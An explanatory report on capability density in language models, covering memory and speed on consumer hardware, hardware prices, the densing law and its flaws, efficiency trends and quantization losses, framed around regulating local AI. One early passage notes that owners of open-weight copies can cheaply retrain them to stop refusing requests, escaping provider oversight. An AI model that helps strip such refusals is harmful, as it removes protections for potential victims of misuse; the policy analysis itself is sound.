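# Is there a ceiling on capability density, and what would it mean for governing local AI models?

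## What is capability density, and what can a home computer run?

Capability density measures how much a language model can do for its size. A language model is a program that continues text, and its size is the number of learned values it contains. Density has risen fast since 2023. Work that once needed a data centre now runs on a laptop or the graphics card of a gaming PC, and nobody has established where the rise will stop. There may be a density ceiling, a level of capability that no model of a given size and memory footprint can exceed, however developers train it. Alternatively, small machines may keep gaining every capability of the largest ones after some delay.

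Which of these is true matters to regulators. Training a leading model takes a data centre, which few companies can afford, so much of AI governance works through those companies. Governments can inspect them or set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training that triggers legal requirements. Such rules work only while dangerous capabilities require large machines. If a model that could seriously help someone break into a hospital network ran on a home computer, no provider could refuse the request or close the user's account. If models of that size level off before they become dangerous, it still makes sense to regulate data centres, and policing private computers would be expensive and achieve little.

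### Training a model and running one

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all of that computation is multiplying numbers by the model's parameters, or weights, which are learned values. A model's size is the number of parameters it has, and a model small enough for a home computer may have 30 billion.

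Training sets a model's parameters and takes far more computation than running the model afterwards. A common approximation, which *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also uses, is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, would therefore take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A graphics card that sustained 200 trillion operations a second would need more than 400 years. Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the same card could do the arithmetic for each token in under a thousandth of a second.

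So a home computer cannot train a capable model from scratch, but it can run one that somebody else paid to train, provided the developer has published the weights. With an online service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's machines and users send in their questions, which lets the company watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. The owner of a copy can also train it a little further, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, names privacy as the real selling point for many buyers, since their data never leaves the machine, but a regulator would see the same property as a lack of oversight.

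Open-weight models can be too large to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory even after heavy compression, and almost no household has that much. In this report, "local model" means only a model that runs on hardware a private person can buy, such as one gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop.

### Memory and speed

To run at a useful pace, a model has to have its parameters in fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes 60 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces the size to 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy.

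Real files are slightly larger than this. The community article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 27B at 15 GB in a four-bit format, while multiplication gives 13.5 GB. Four-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the weights and usually keep a few sensitive layers at higher precision. The machine also needs memory for intermediate results from every token of the conversation so far, which can take up several gigabytes for a long document.

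Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. To write one token the processor has to read every weight which that token uses, and for a single user the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its generation, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s. A 15 GB model on that card can therefore generate at most 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. The 2026 MacBook Pro, at 614 GB/s, could generate at most about 41 tokens per second with the same model. A data centre can generate more tokens each time it reads the weights from memory because it can apply them to many users' requests at once.

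Measured speeds fall somewhat below the limit. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits requires reading about 40 GB per token, which limits the previous MacBook Pro (546 GB/s) to nearly 14 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12. That is tolerable for chat but much less comfortable for models that write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer and often improves it. Six thousand tokens of reasoning take 50 seconds at 120 tokens per second and 10 minutes at 10 tokens per second.

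A mixture-of-experts design avoids much of the speed problem. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small router inside the model selects a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for that token, the active parameters, have to be read, so their number determines the speed. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must be ready in memory, and the memory requirement depends on the total number of parameters.

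OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B shows the effect. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and it fills 63 GB. On the laptop that ran the 70-billion-parameter dense model slowly, it generates 40 to 60 tokens per second. The formula's upper bound is about 200. The actual speed is well below that because the active weights take so little time to read that the machine's other work takes up a larger share of the time per token.

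DeepSeek V4 Flash takes the same idea further, with 284 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. It would need 568 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 142 GB even at a uniform four bits, too much for a 128 GB laptop. The programmer antirez published an 80.8 GB version that fits because it stores most of the experts at about two bits and the more sensitive parts at eight.

### What people can buy in late 2026

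Phones, at the bottom of the range, have perhaps 8 to 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and other apps share, so their practical limit is a model with a few billion parameters. A four-billion-parameter model needs about 2 GB at four bits. The team that devised capability density builds models for such devices, including, according to Tsinghua University, the MiniCPM series. According to Ackerman, most consumer laptops also have 8 or 16 GB, while gaming and creator laptops have up to 32 GB. A 15 GB model is therefore too large for an ordinary laptop but feasible on one with 32 GB.

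Gaming cards with 24 to 32 GB can run a 30-billion-parameter model at four bits, with room left for a long conversation, but they have become very expensive. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, and by September 2026 TechSpot, a hardware review site, put the average price at about $5,000. In October the card was missing from Nvidia's store, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* found it at $8,500 on Amazon. Prices for cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, reported a 35% increase in three months. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) attributes the increases to AI companies' demand for chips, higher memory prices and manufacturers' preference for business customers.

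The next step up from gaming cards is a small desktop with 128 GB of memory shared between the main processor and the graphics processor. AMD says this is enough for models of up to 200 billion parameters, which at four bits per parameter would take 100 GB and leave about a fifth of the memory free. The prices of these desktops have diverged. Nvidia's DGX Spark launched at $3,999, but the 128 GB version had reached $6,995 by October, according to Funk (2026), *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. Nvidia responded with a 64 GB version, which still costs more than the 128 GB version did at launch. AMD's rival machine had a list price of $3,999 in HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* (2026). Computers with the same family of chip, Strix Halo, have stayed near that price, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which compared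 prices on the makers' US stores on 28 November.

The table applies AMD's margin of about a fifth to every machine.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | about 50 billion parameters | $6,500 (November) | TechSpot |
| GB10 desktop, reduced memory | 64 GB | about 100 billion | $4,999 (October) | Funk |
| Strix Halo machine | 128 GB | about 200 billion | from $3,499.99 (November) | Voltgrid News |
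| RTX Spark machine | 128 GB | about 200 billion | from $5,999.99 (November) | Voltgrid News |
| GB10 desktop | 128 GB | about 200 billion | $7,901 in stock (November) | Voltgrid News |

The cheapest machine with 128 GB costs little more than half as much as the gaming card with 32 GB, but it is slower. Strix Halo reads memory at roughly a quarter of a terabyte per second, which limits a 15 GB dense model to about 17 tokens per second, so mixture-of-experts models suit it much better. These prices deter casual users and slow the spread of capable machines, but they are a weak obstacle to a criminal group or a determined individual. They also don't affect what a model of a given size can be trained to do.

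### Density, and three claims about it

Xiao and colleagues define capability density by comparison with a reference family, a set of models built to one recipe at many sizes. Take any model and note its score on a group of tests. Work out how many parameters a reference model would need for the same score, and divide that figure by the number the model actually has. MiniCPM-3-4B, with about four billion parameters, came out at around 3, so it performed like a reference model of about 12 billion. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, scored below 0.1, which means that a reference model a tenth of its size would have done as well. (The first version of the paper used the name "capacity density".)

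A density figure is meaningful only relative to the chosen tests and reference family, so it is useful mainly for comparing models. It is also based on parameter count, while whether a model fits on a home computer depends on its size in bytes. If a four-bit copy of a 16-bit model kept its full score, it would have the same density but take a quarter of the memory. Density also leaves out the computation a model uses on each question. Xiao and colleagues suggest that, as chains of thought grow in importance, density should move to a measure based on operations.

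People who write about local AI often treat three claims as one, although one can be true when another is false. The first is that a fixed ability needs ever fewer parameters. Xiao and colleagues give the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which in February 2024 matched or beat Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with about 35% of its parameters.

A different claim is that models of a fixed size keep getting more capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* comes close to testing this by tracking the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at successive dates. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. The best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. It barely changed in the first year, then jumped with gpt-oss-120B and again in April 2026.

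Part of that rise came from fitting more parameters into the same memory, since the 2024 leader had 70 billion and the 2026 leader had 284 billion. But Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with well under half the parameters of the 2024 leader, so fitting in more parameters cannot be the main explanation. Some of the gain comes from writing a chain of thought, which takes extra time, whereas adding parameters takes extra memory. The scores are also for full-precision versions running in data centres, and according to the article, a four-bit copy of a dense model scores one to three points lower.

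The remaining claim is that the gap is shrinking between local models and the frontier, meaning the most capable models of any size at a given date. Ackerman has the impression that local models are "getting pretty close" to the leading online ones for everyday tasks. Whether or not that is right, the gap depends on the progress of both local and frontier models, so it can shrink because the frontier has slowed, or widen even while local models are improving faster than ever.

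Only the claim about fixed size bears directly on a ceiling. If 30-billion-parameter models reached their limit tomorrow, the number of parameters needed for any older ability could keep falling for years, as models with eight billion and then three billion parameters caught up. A chart of that decline would show healthy progress, but none of it would bring a new ability within reach of a gaming card. Density can mislead in the same way, because it rises whether a model scores higher at the same size or gets the same score at a smaller one. Xiao and colleagues fitted their growth trend to the densest model at each date, whatever its size, so the trend does not track progress at any single size.

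The answer may also differ between abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 and found that newer models recalled facts no better than older ones with the same number of parameters, although scores on reasoning tests rose sharply over the same period.

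## How fast has capability per parameter been rising?

Xiao and colleagues, who defined capability density, estimated in a 2024 preprint that the density of the best open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the densing law. At that rate, a model released in January would be matched by the following January by one with a twelfth of its parameters. Researchers who track prices or training costs have mostly found slower progress, partly because they measure different things and partly because of how Xiao and colleagues convert a test score into a number of parameters.

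### From a test score to an effective size

The hard part of calculating a model's density is finding its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Nobody can train a reference model at every size, so Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and extrapolated from their results.

They started from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, so lower is better. They calculated it only on the answers to test questions. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write out the reasoning behind each answer, so that the loss covered the working as well as the final result. They trained each reference model on several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted this equation:

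L = a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. The N term shrinks as models get larger, and the D term shrinks as they train on more text.

Models this small do little better than guess on the tests, so their scores could not show how loss relates to score. For that step the team used stronger models, from its own MiniCPM-3 series, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

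S = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − L₀)))

S is the score, d is roughly the score from guessing, and c + d is the curve's upper limit. L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and γ, which is negative, sets the curve's steepness. The score stays near d while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near c + d.

To find a model's effective size, the team ran both steps backwards. The score gives an inferred loss, L̂, and the inferred loss gives a size, N̂. Because loss also depends on the amount of training text, they had to fix that amount for the reference model, and they chose D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

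L̂ = L₀ − (1/γ) · ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = (a / (L̂ − b/D₀^β))^(1/α)

Comparing MiniCPM-1-2.4B with Mistral-7B is the simplest use of the method. The two models scored about the same, so the equations give them about the same effective size. MiniCPM was therefore about 7 ÷ 2.4, or 2.9, times as dense as Mistral. The models were released 127 days apart, which implies that density doubled roughly every twelve weeks. This is only one pair, and the team that chose it also built MiniCPM. Still, comparisons at equal scores are the most trustworthy evidence the method can produce, because the choice of reference models affects the result only when scores differ.

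### The fitted trend

For the trend over time, Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models, starting with Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023. A base model has had no further training to follow instructions. The team excluded instruction-tuned models because their training data may contain questions similar to the tests. There were five tests: MMLU (exam-style knowledge questions), BBH (logic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). The team then took the densest model at each date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its density:

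ln ρ_max = A·t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since Llama-1. The preprint's summary gives A ≈ 0.007, a doubling every 3.3 months, and an R² of about 0.93, meaning that the line accounts for about 93% of the variation. The detailed results instead give A ≈ 0.0073, a doubling every 95 days, and an R² of 0.912. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the line is fitted to successive record highs, which can only rise.

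The team also looked further back, using only MMLU and models since GPT-3. Before ChatGPT's release, A was about 0.0048, or a doubling every 144 days. They attribute the later speed-up to more investment and to more good open-weight models that other researchers could build on.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is growth by a factor of about 11 a year, compared with 12 in the preprint, so adding 22 models hardly changed the estimate.

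Five of the preprint's nine authors list an affiliation with ModelBest, a company that builds small models for phones and other devices. They have a commercial interest in showing that small models improve quickly, and one of the densest models in their data, MiniCPM-3-4B, is their own. But the trend does not depend on their models alone, since Google's Gemma-2-9B has about the same density, around 3.

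### Problems with the method

The formula for effective size divides by the difference between the inferred loss and b/D₀^β, the loss that an infinitely large reference model would still have after training on a trillion tokens. As a model's inferred loss approaches that value, its effective size goes to infinity.

To illustrate how quickly this happens with invented numbers, suppose α is 1/3, b/D₀^β is 0.10, and a reference model with 10 billion parameters has a loss of 0.30.

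| Loss inferred from the score | Gap above 0.10 | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 billion parameters |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 80 billion |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 640 billion |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 10 trillion |
| 0.10 | 0 | infinite |

Reducing the loss from 0.30 to 0.20 multiplies the effective size by 8. A reduction less than a third as large, from 0.15 to 0.12, multiplies it by almost 16. Below 0.10 the formula has no solution. The S-curve makes this worse because it is flat near the top, where a small rise in score implies a large fall in loss. The inferred loss falls without limit as the score approaches c + d, so it reaches 0.10 at some score below c + d. A small model with that score would have infinite density while still getting some questions wrong.

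Newer models tend to score higher, so the distortion raises the measured growth rate as well as individual densities. The distortion was probably moderate in 2024, because the densest models had effective sizes of only about 12 to 27 billion parameters. It must be larger for the much stronger models of 2026.

Density could keep growing exponentially even if there is a ceiling on what small models can do, so the densing law is not an argument against one. With α at 1/3, each doubling of effective size removes only about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor of 0.10. Effective size could go on doubling every few months while the loss slowly approached 0.10 and the score levelled off.

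The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, which causes a different problem. Longer training counts as higher density even when nothing else has improved. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. In the invented example, with β at 0.3, a four-billion-parameter model built exactly to the reference recipe but trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a density of about 2. Longer training may also have raised the density of a real model, MiniCPM-3-4B, which is 3. The reference models used its training corpus, so a better corpus can hardly explain that figure. Longer training, a better design or errors in the extrapolation are more likely explanations.

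Gains from longer training are also limited. In the fitted equation, a model with N parameters can never get its loss below a/N^α, however much text it trains on. Going lower with the same number of parameters requires changing how the model is built or trained. Xiao and colleagues expect developers to keep raising α through better data, algorithms and architectures, but they don't measure how far it can rise. They expect the trend to last "a considerable period" because investment is so heavy. Heavy investment is a reason to expect continued effort, but it is weak evidence of what that effort can achieve.

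Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. The largest reference model has 828 million parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens. To give MiniCPM-3-4B an effective size of 12 billion parameters at a trillion tokens, the team had to extend the equation to nearly 15 times that size and 20 times that much text. They tested the S-curve by fitting it to models with fewer than four billion parameters and using it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were good, but this tested only the step from loss to score, not the step from size to loss, which depends heavily on α. Halving the gap multiplies effective size by 5.7 if α is 0.4 and by 10 if it is 0.3.

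Problems with the tests probably also make progress look faster than it is. Public test questions end up in training data, and developers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Both problems probably affect newer models more. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this by using base models, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix instruction data into base training too. They also preferred scores from the developers' own technical reports, and developers have an incentive to present their models favourably.

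Saturated tests, on which the best models all score close to the maximum, can hide progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test can only distinguish between models if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. In *Intelligence density* (2026), the industry-research site AIMultiple reports that GPT-4 averaged 90.2 on a group of older tests and 17.3 on a harder group. A later model therefore had almost no room to score higher on the older tests.

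A single density figure also averages over skills that have improved at very different rates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best 13-billion-parameter models now reach about 94% on hard mathematics problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which demands more knowledge. On rare facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no rise in capability per parameter over time.

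### Model size on a public leaderboard

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar rate without using reference models. Puri, a researcher at the RAND research institute, downloaded results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given average and recorded their 25th-percentile size (a quarter of them were smaller). For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar for each test separately.

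This method avoids extrapolation and cannot produce an infinite size. Because it uses the 25th percentile, it is also less sensitive to a single outlier than a line fitted through record-holders. But it depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one small model that has just crossed the 35% threshold, the 25th percentile falls even though the smallest capable model is no smaller than before.

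The similar rates in the two studies are also not fully independent evidence. Both studies use BBH and MATH, and Puri's MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Leaked questions and benchmark tuning could therefore inflate both results, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have fitted models to the tests. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so the tenfold fall applies to middling performance for open-weight models, well short of the frontier.

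Puri also grouped Meta's Llama models into three size classes to measure progress at a fixed size, the trend that matters for a ceiling. All three classes improved over time and ended up fairly close together, at around 45%, so the smaller Llamas had caught up with the larger ones on these tests. The data cannot show how much more any of them could have improved with a better training recipe.

### Falling prices

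The price of running a model is another measure of efficiency. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, and a better model cost $0.075 by August 2024. They calculate that prices halved about every 2.6 months, a rate that would cut them by a factor of roughly 25 in a year. But the price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, and models that write long chains of thought need many more.

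*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on competition mathematics. When they included all models, progress was slower by almost a factor of two.

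Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and perhaps from companies cutting their profit margins, rather than from better models. To reduce the influence of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should sell for close to what they cost to run because any hosting company can offer them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year as their estimate of progress in the models and the software that runs them.

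The rate varied widely with the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. This is consistent with new abilities getting cheaper very quickly at first and then more slowly. Another possible explanation, suggested in the paper, is that the stronger models make more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, there were only 21 data points from 19 models. The average fall was similar, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no progress.

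Price is a poor guide to whether a model will fit on a home computer. A mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run but too large to fit, while a small model that fits easily may need such a long chain of thought that it costs as much per answer as a larger one.

*Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) uses electrical power instead of price. It reports that local models' accuracy per unit of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year if the period was two full years. This figure includes gains from better chips. It will also look small compared with a change in effective size because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 45% to 90% at the same power has only doubled on this measure.

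### Falling training costs

Other studies measure how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical framework that assigns each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. This let them compare old and new models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They then separated the gains due to more training computation from those due to better software, meaning both algorithms and data, and found that the computation needed for the same capability falls about sixfold a year.

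Other methods give very different answers. Anson Ho, that study's first author, reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Central estimates run from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, with far wider uncertainty ranges. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed such a rate to model AI speeding up its own development, and found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude, more than those for any other input.

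Ho gives several reasons for the spread. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so most studies rest on few data points. The statistical models often rest on the false assumption that every laboratory has equally good software at a given date. Distillation makes a small model look as if it took little computation to train, because estimates usually leave out the computation that went into its teacher. Some innovations also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments that Ho cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A rate measured on the largest training runs may therefore not apply to small ones.

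OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, but it has roughly a ninth as many parameters and does much better on MMLU. Ho compares OpenAI's models in this way and estimates that training efficiency has improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Why the rates differ

| What falls, for the same score | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, densest model | 12 (preprint), 11 (journal version) | Xiao and colleagues; Tsinghua University |
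| Parameters, 25th percentile of capable models | about 10 | Puri |
| Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same, without hardware gains and with open-weight models only | about 3 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training computation | about 6 | Ho and colleagues |
| Training computation, best guess from several studies | 10 (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |

Similar numbers in this table do not confirm one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three well-known estimates that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8 months refers to the computation needed to train a model, while the 7½ months, from Gundlach and colleagues, refers to the cost of using one.

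Gains in training efficiency can be compared with gains in density because training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. If developers reduce both in the same proportion, a tenfold saving in computation means about 3.2 times fewer parameters, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10, and a sixfold saving means about 2.4 times fewer. The densing law's factor of 11 is far above both.

Much of the difference probably comes from how developers choose to spend computation. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only cost, because the model will be cheap to run afterwards. This raises density without making training more efficient. The rest may come from the inflation of high scores and from benchmark tuning, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

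Estimates based on parameter count are the most relevant to home computers, but they also have the weakest controls for leaked test questions and for training aimed at the tests. Between 2023 and early 2025, the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score fell roughly tenfold a year. The size needed for the same practical usefulness probably fell more slowly.

### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have extended the densing law's fit beyond April 2025, and the original tests would make that hard. If density had kept doubling every 3.5 months from Gemma-2-9B's value of 3 in June 2024, it would now be about 1,000. A four-billion-parameter model would then have an effective size of 4 trillion parameters. That effective size would mean very little, because a reference model that large would have four parameters for every token of its training text, which is far from how anyone trains a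 model.

AIMultiple publishes the only density index that covers 2026, with 99 models up to October of that year. The index rose by 105% between 2025 and 2026, after rising by 362% the year before. AIMultiple warns that the earlier rise is exaggerated because few models from 2024 had scores on the harder tests, so growth may have slowed less than it appears. Scores on those tests are now also nearing the maximum, with the average capability score reaching 90 in 2026.

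AIMultiple's index also differs from the densing law's measure because it divides a model's score by its active parameters and by its price, without converting the score into an effective size. Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B ranks as the densest open-weight model on the index because of its result on a single benchmark and because only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active. A doubling of this index in a year therefore cannot show whether the densing law has slowed.

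Counting active rather than total parameters can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B have almost the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's model uses 13 billion parameters per token and Qwen's uses all 27 billion, so DeepSeek's is about twice as dense by AIMultiple's method. But DeepSeek's model stores 284 billion parameters in total, which makes Qwen's about ten times as dense per stored parameter. Of the two, only Qwen's fits on a gaming card.

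## How far can the same model be squeezed into less memory?

Quantization is the main reason a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming card, but most of the memory it can save is already being saved. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory use by a factor of four. The best method of late 2026 cuts it by perhaps another factor of 1.6, and at about 2 bits per weight even that method loses a good deal of capability.

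### Rounding the weights

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, so a quantizer must replace each weight with one of at most 16 levels. The simplest method divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale, which is the spacing between its levels. For example, if the largest weight in a block of eight is 0.70 and the levels are numbered from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the software multiplies that number by the scale to approximate the original weight.

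| Original weight | Stored code | Restored weight | Restored weight if the 0.70 were 2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.56 | −6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

No restored weight is off by more than 0.05, half the scale. The last column shows the effect of one outlier, a weight of 2.80. It raises the scale to 0.40, so three different negative weights all become −0.4 and three small positive ones become 0.

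Small blocks limit how many weights an outlier affects, but each block has to store its own scale. A 16-bit scale for eight weights adds 2 bits per weight, which is too much when the aim is to save memory. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives 128 weights as the typical block size, at which the scale adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Many quantizers also multiply the weights by a random rotation, which spreads each large value across many weights, and reverse it when the model runs. Better methods round the weights to preserve each layer's output on sample text (the calibration data) and accept larger errors in weights that have little effect on that output.

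There is a hard limit to how good the rounding can get. After a random rotation the weights roughly follow a bell curve, and for independent values of that kind, information theory gives the smallest possible mean squared error at b bits per weight:

smallest error = variance × 4^(−b)

At 2 bits per weight, the minimum possible error is 0.0625 of the variance. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) gives 0.069 for trellis codes, which encode a run of weights jointly. A better number format could therefore remove only about 10% of the error, while each bit dropped multiplies the error by four.

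All of this applies to quantizing a finished model. A developer can also round the weights during training, while updating a more precise copy, so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. This usually works better at low precision, but it requires either access to the original training run or a costly additional run. Anyone who has downloaded a model can quantize it afterwards.

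### What each precision costs

Reducing a model from 16 bits to 8 barely harms its performance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models acted as customer-service agents and had to call software tools over many turns to solve a simulated customer's problem. Their scores did not fall significantly at 8 bits.

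At 4 bits the scores didn't fall significantly either, but one model's behaviour got much worse. On telecom problems, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that went to tools it didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. (Most of these tools existed, but only the customer could use them.) Its final score barely moved, from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only the conversations that succeeded with at most two failed calls, the gap between 16 and 4 bits grew to 16.7 points. Qwen 3.6 rarely made this mistake at 16 bits and hardly made it more often at 4. Quantization mostly multiplied errors that a model was already making, so the loss depends on the model and on how many errors the task allows.

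The measured effect of compression also depends on how the researcher tests it. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of two older small models on twenty tasks with temporary tool failures. Under one prompt, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored either 17.5 points higher or 28.3 points lower than the 8-bit copy, depending on which tasks were counted. Small differences between 8-bit and 4-bit copies in any single study therefore deserve little weight.

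Below 4 bits, short tests no longer reliably predict how well a model does on long tasks. One 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. But it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark on which an agent makes about 150 tool calls per task. Compounding errors could explain much of that drop. If each call had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, an agent would fail about 14% of tasks with 150 calls, and at 0.2% it would fail about 26%. On a test with one step per question, the same increase would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

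Kim then showed that much of this loss was avoidable. Kim calibrated on records of the full-precision model working as a coding agent, whereas most quantizers calibrate on short pieces of web text. The method counts errors only on the tokens the model wrote, ignoring long files and tool outputs. It also gives more bits to the parts of the network where errors do the most harm.

| Qwen3.8-27B, bits per weight | Text model's file | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | AIME |
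|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 54 GB | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0% |

Other developers' files at or below 3 bits solved 24% to 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, although in a different test set-up. Kim's result comes from one model with one attempt per DeepSWE task, and a real loss of about five points at 2.5 bits would be within the statistical error. The calibration data were mostly coding sessions, like the agent tests, so an agent doing other kinds of work might lose more. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports from daily use in a small software business that endless loops and hallucinations are most common in models quantized to fit a consumer graphics card.

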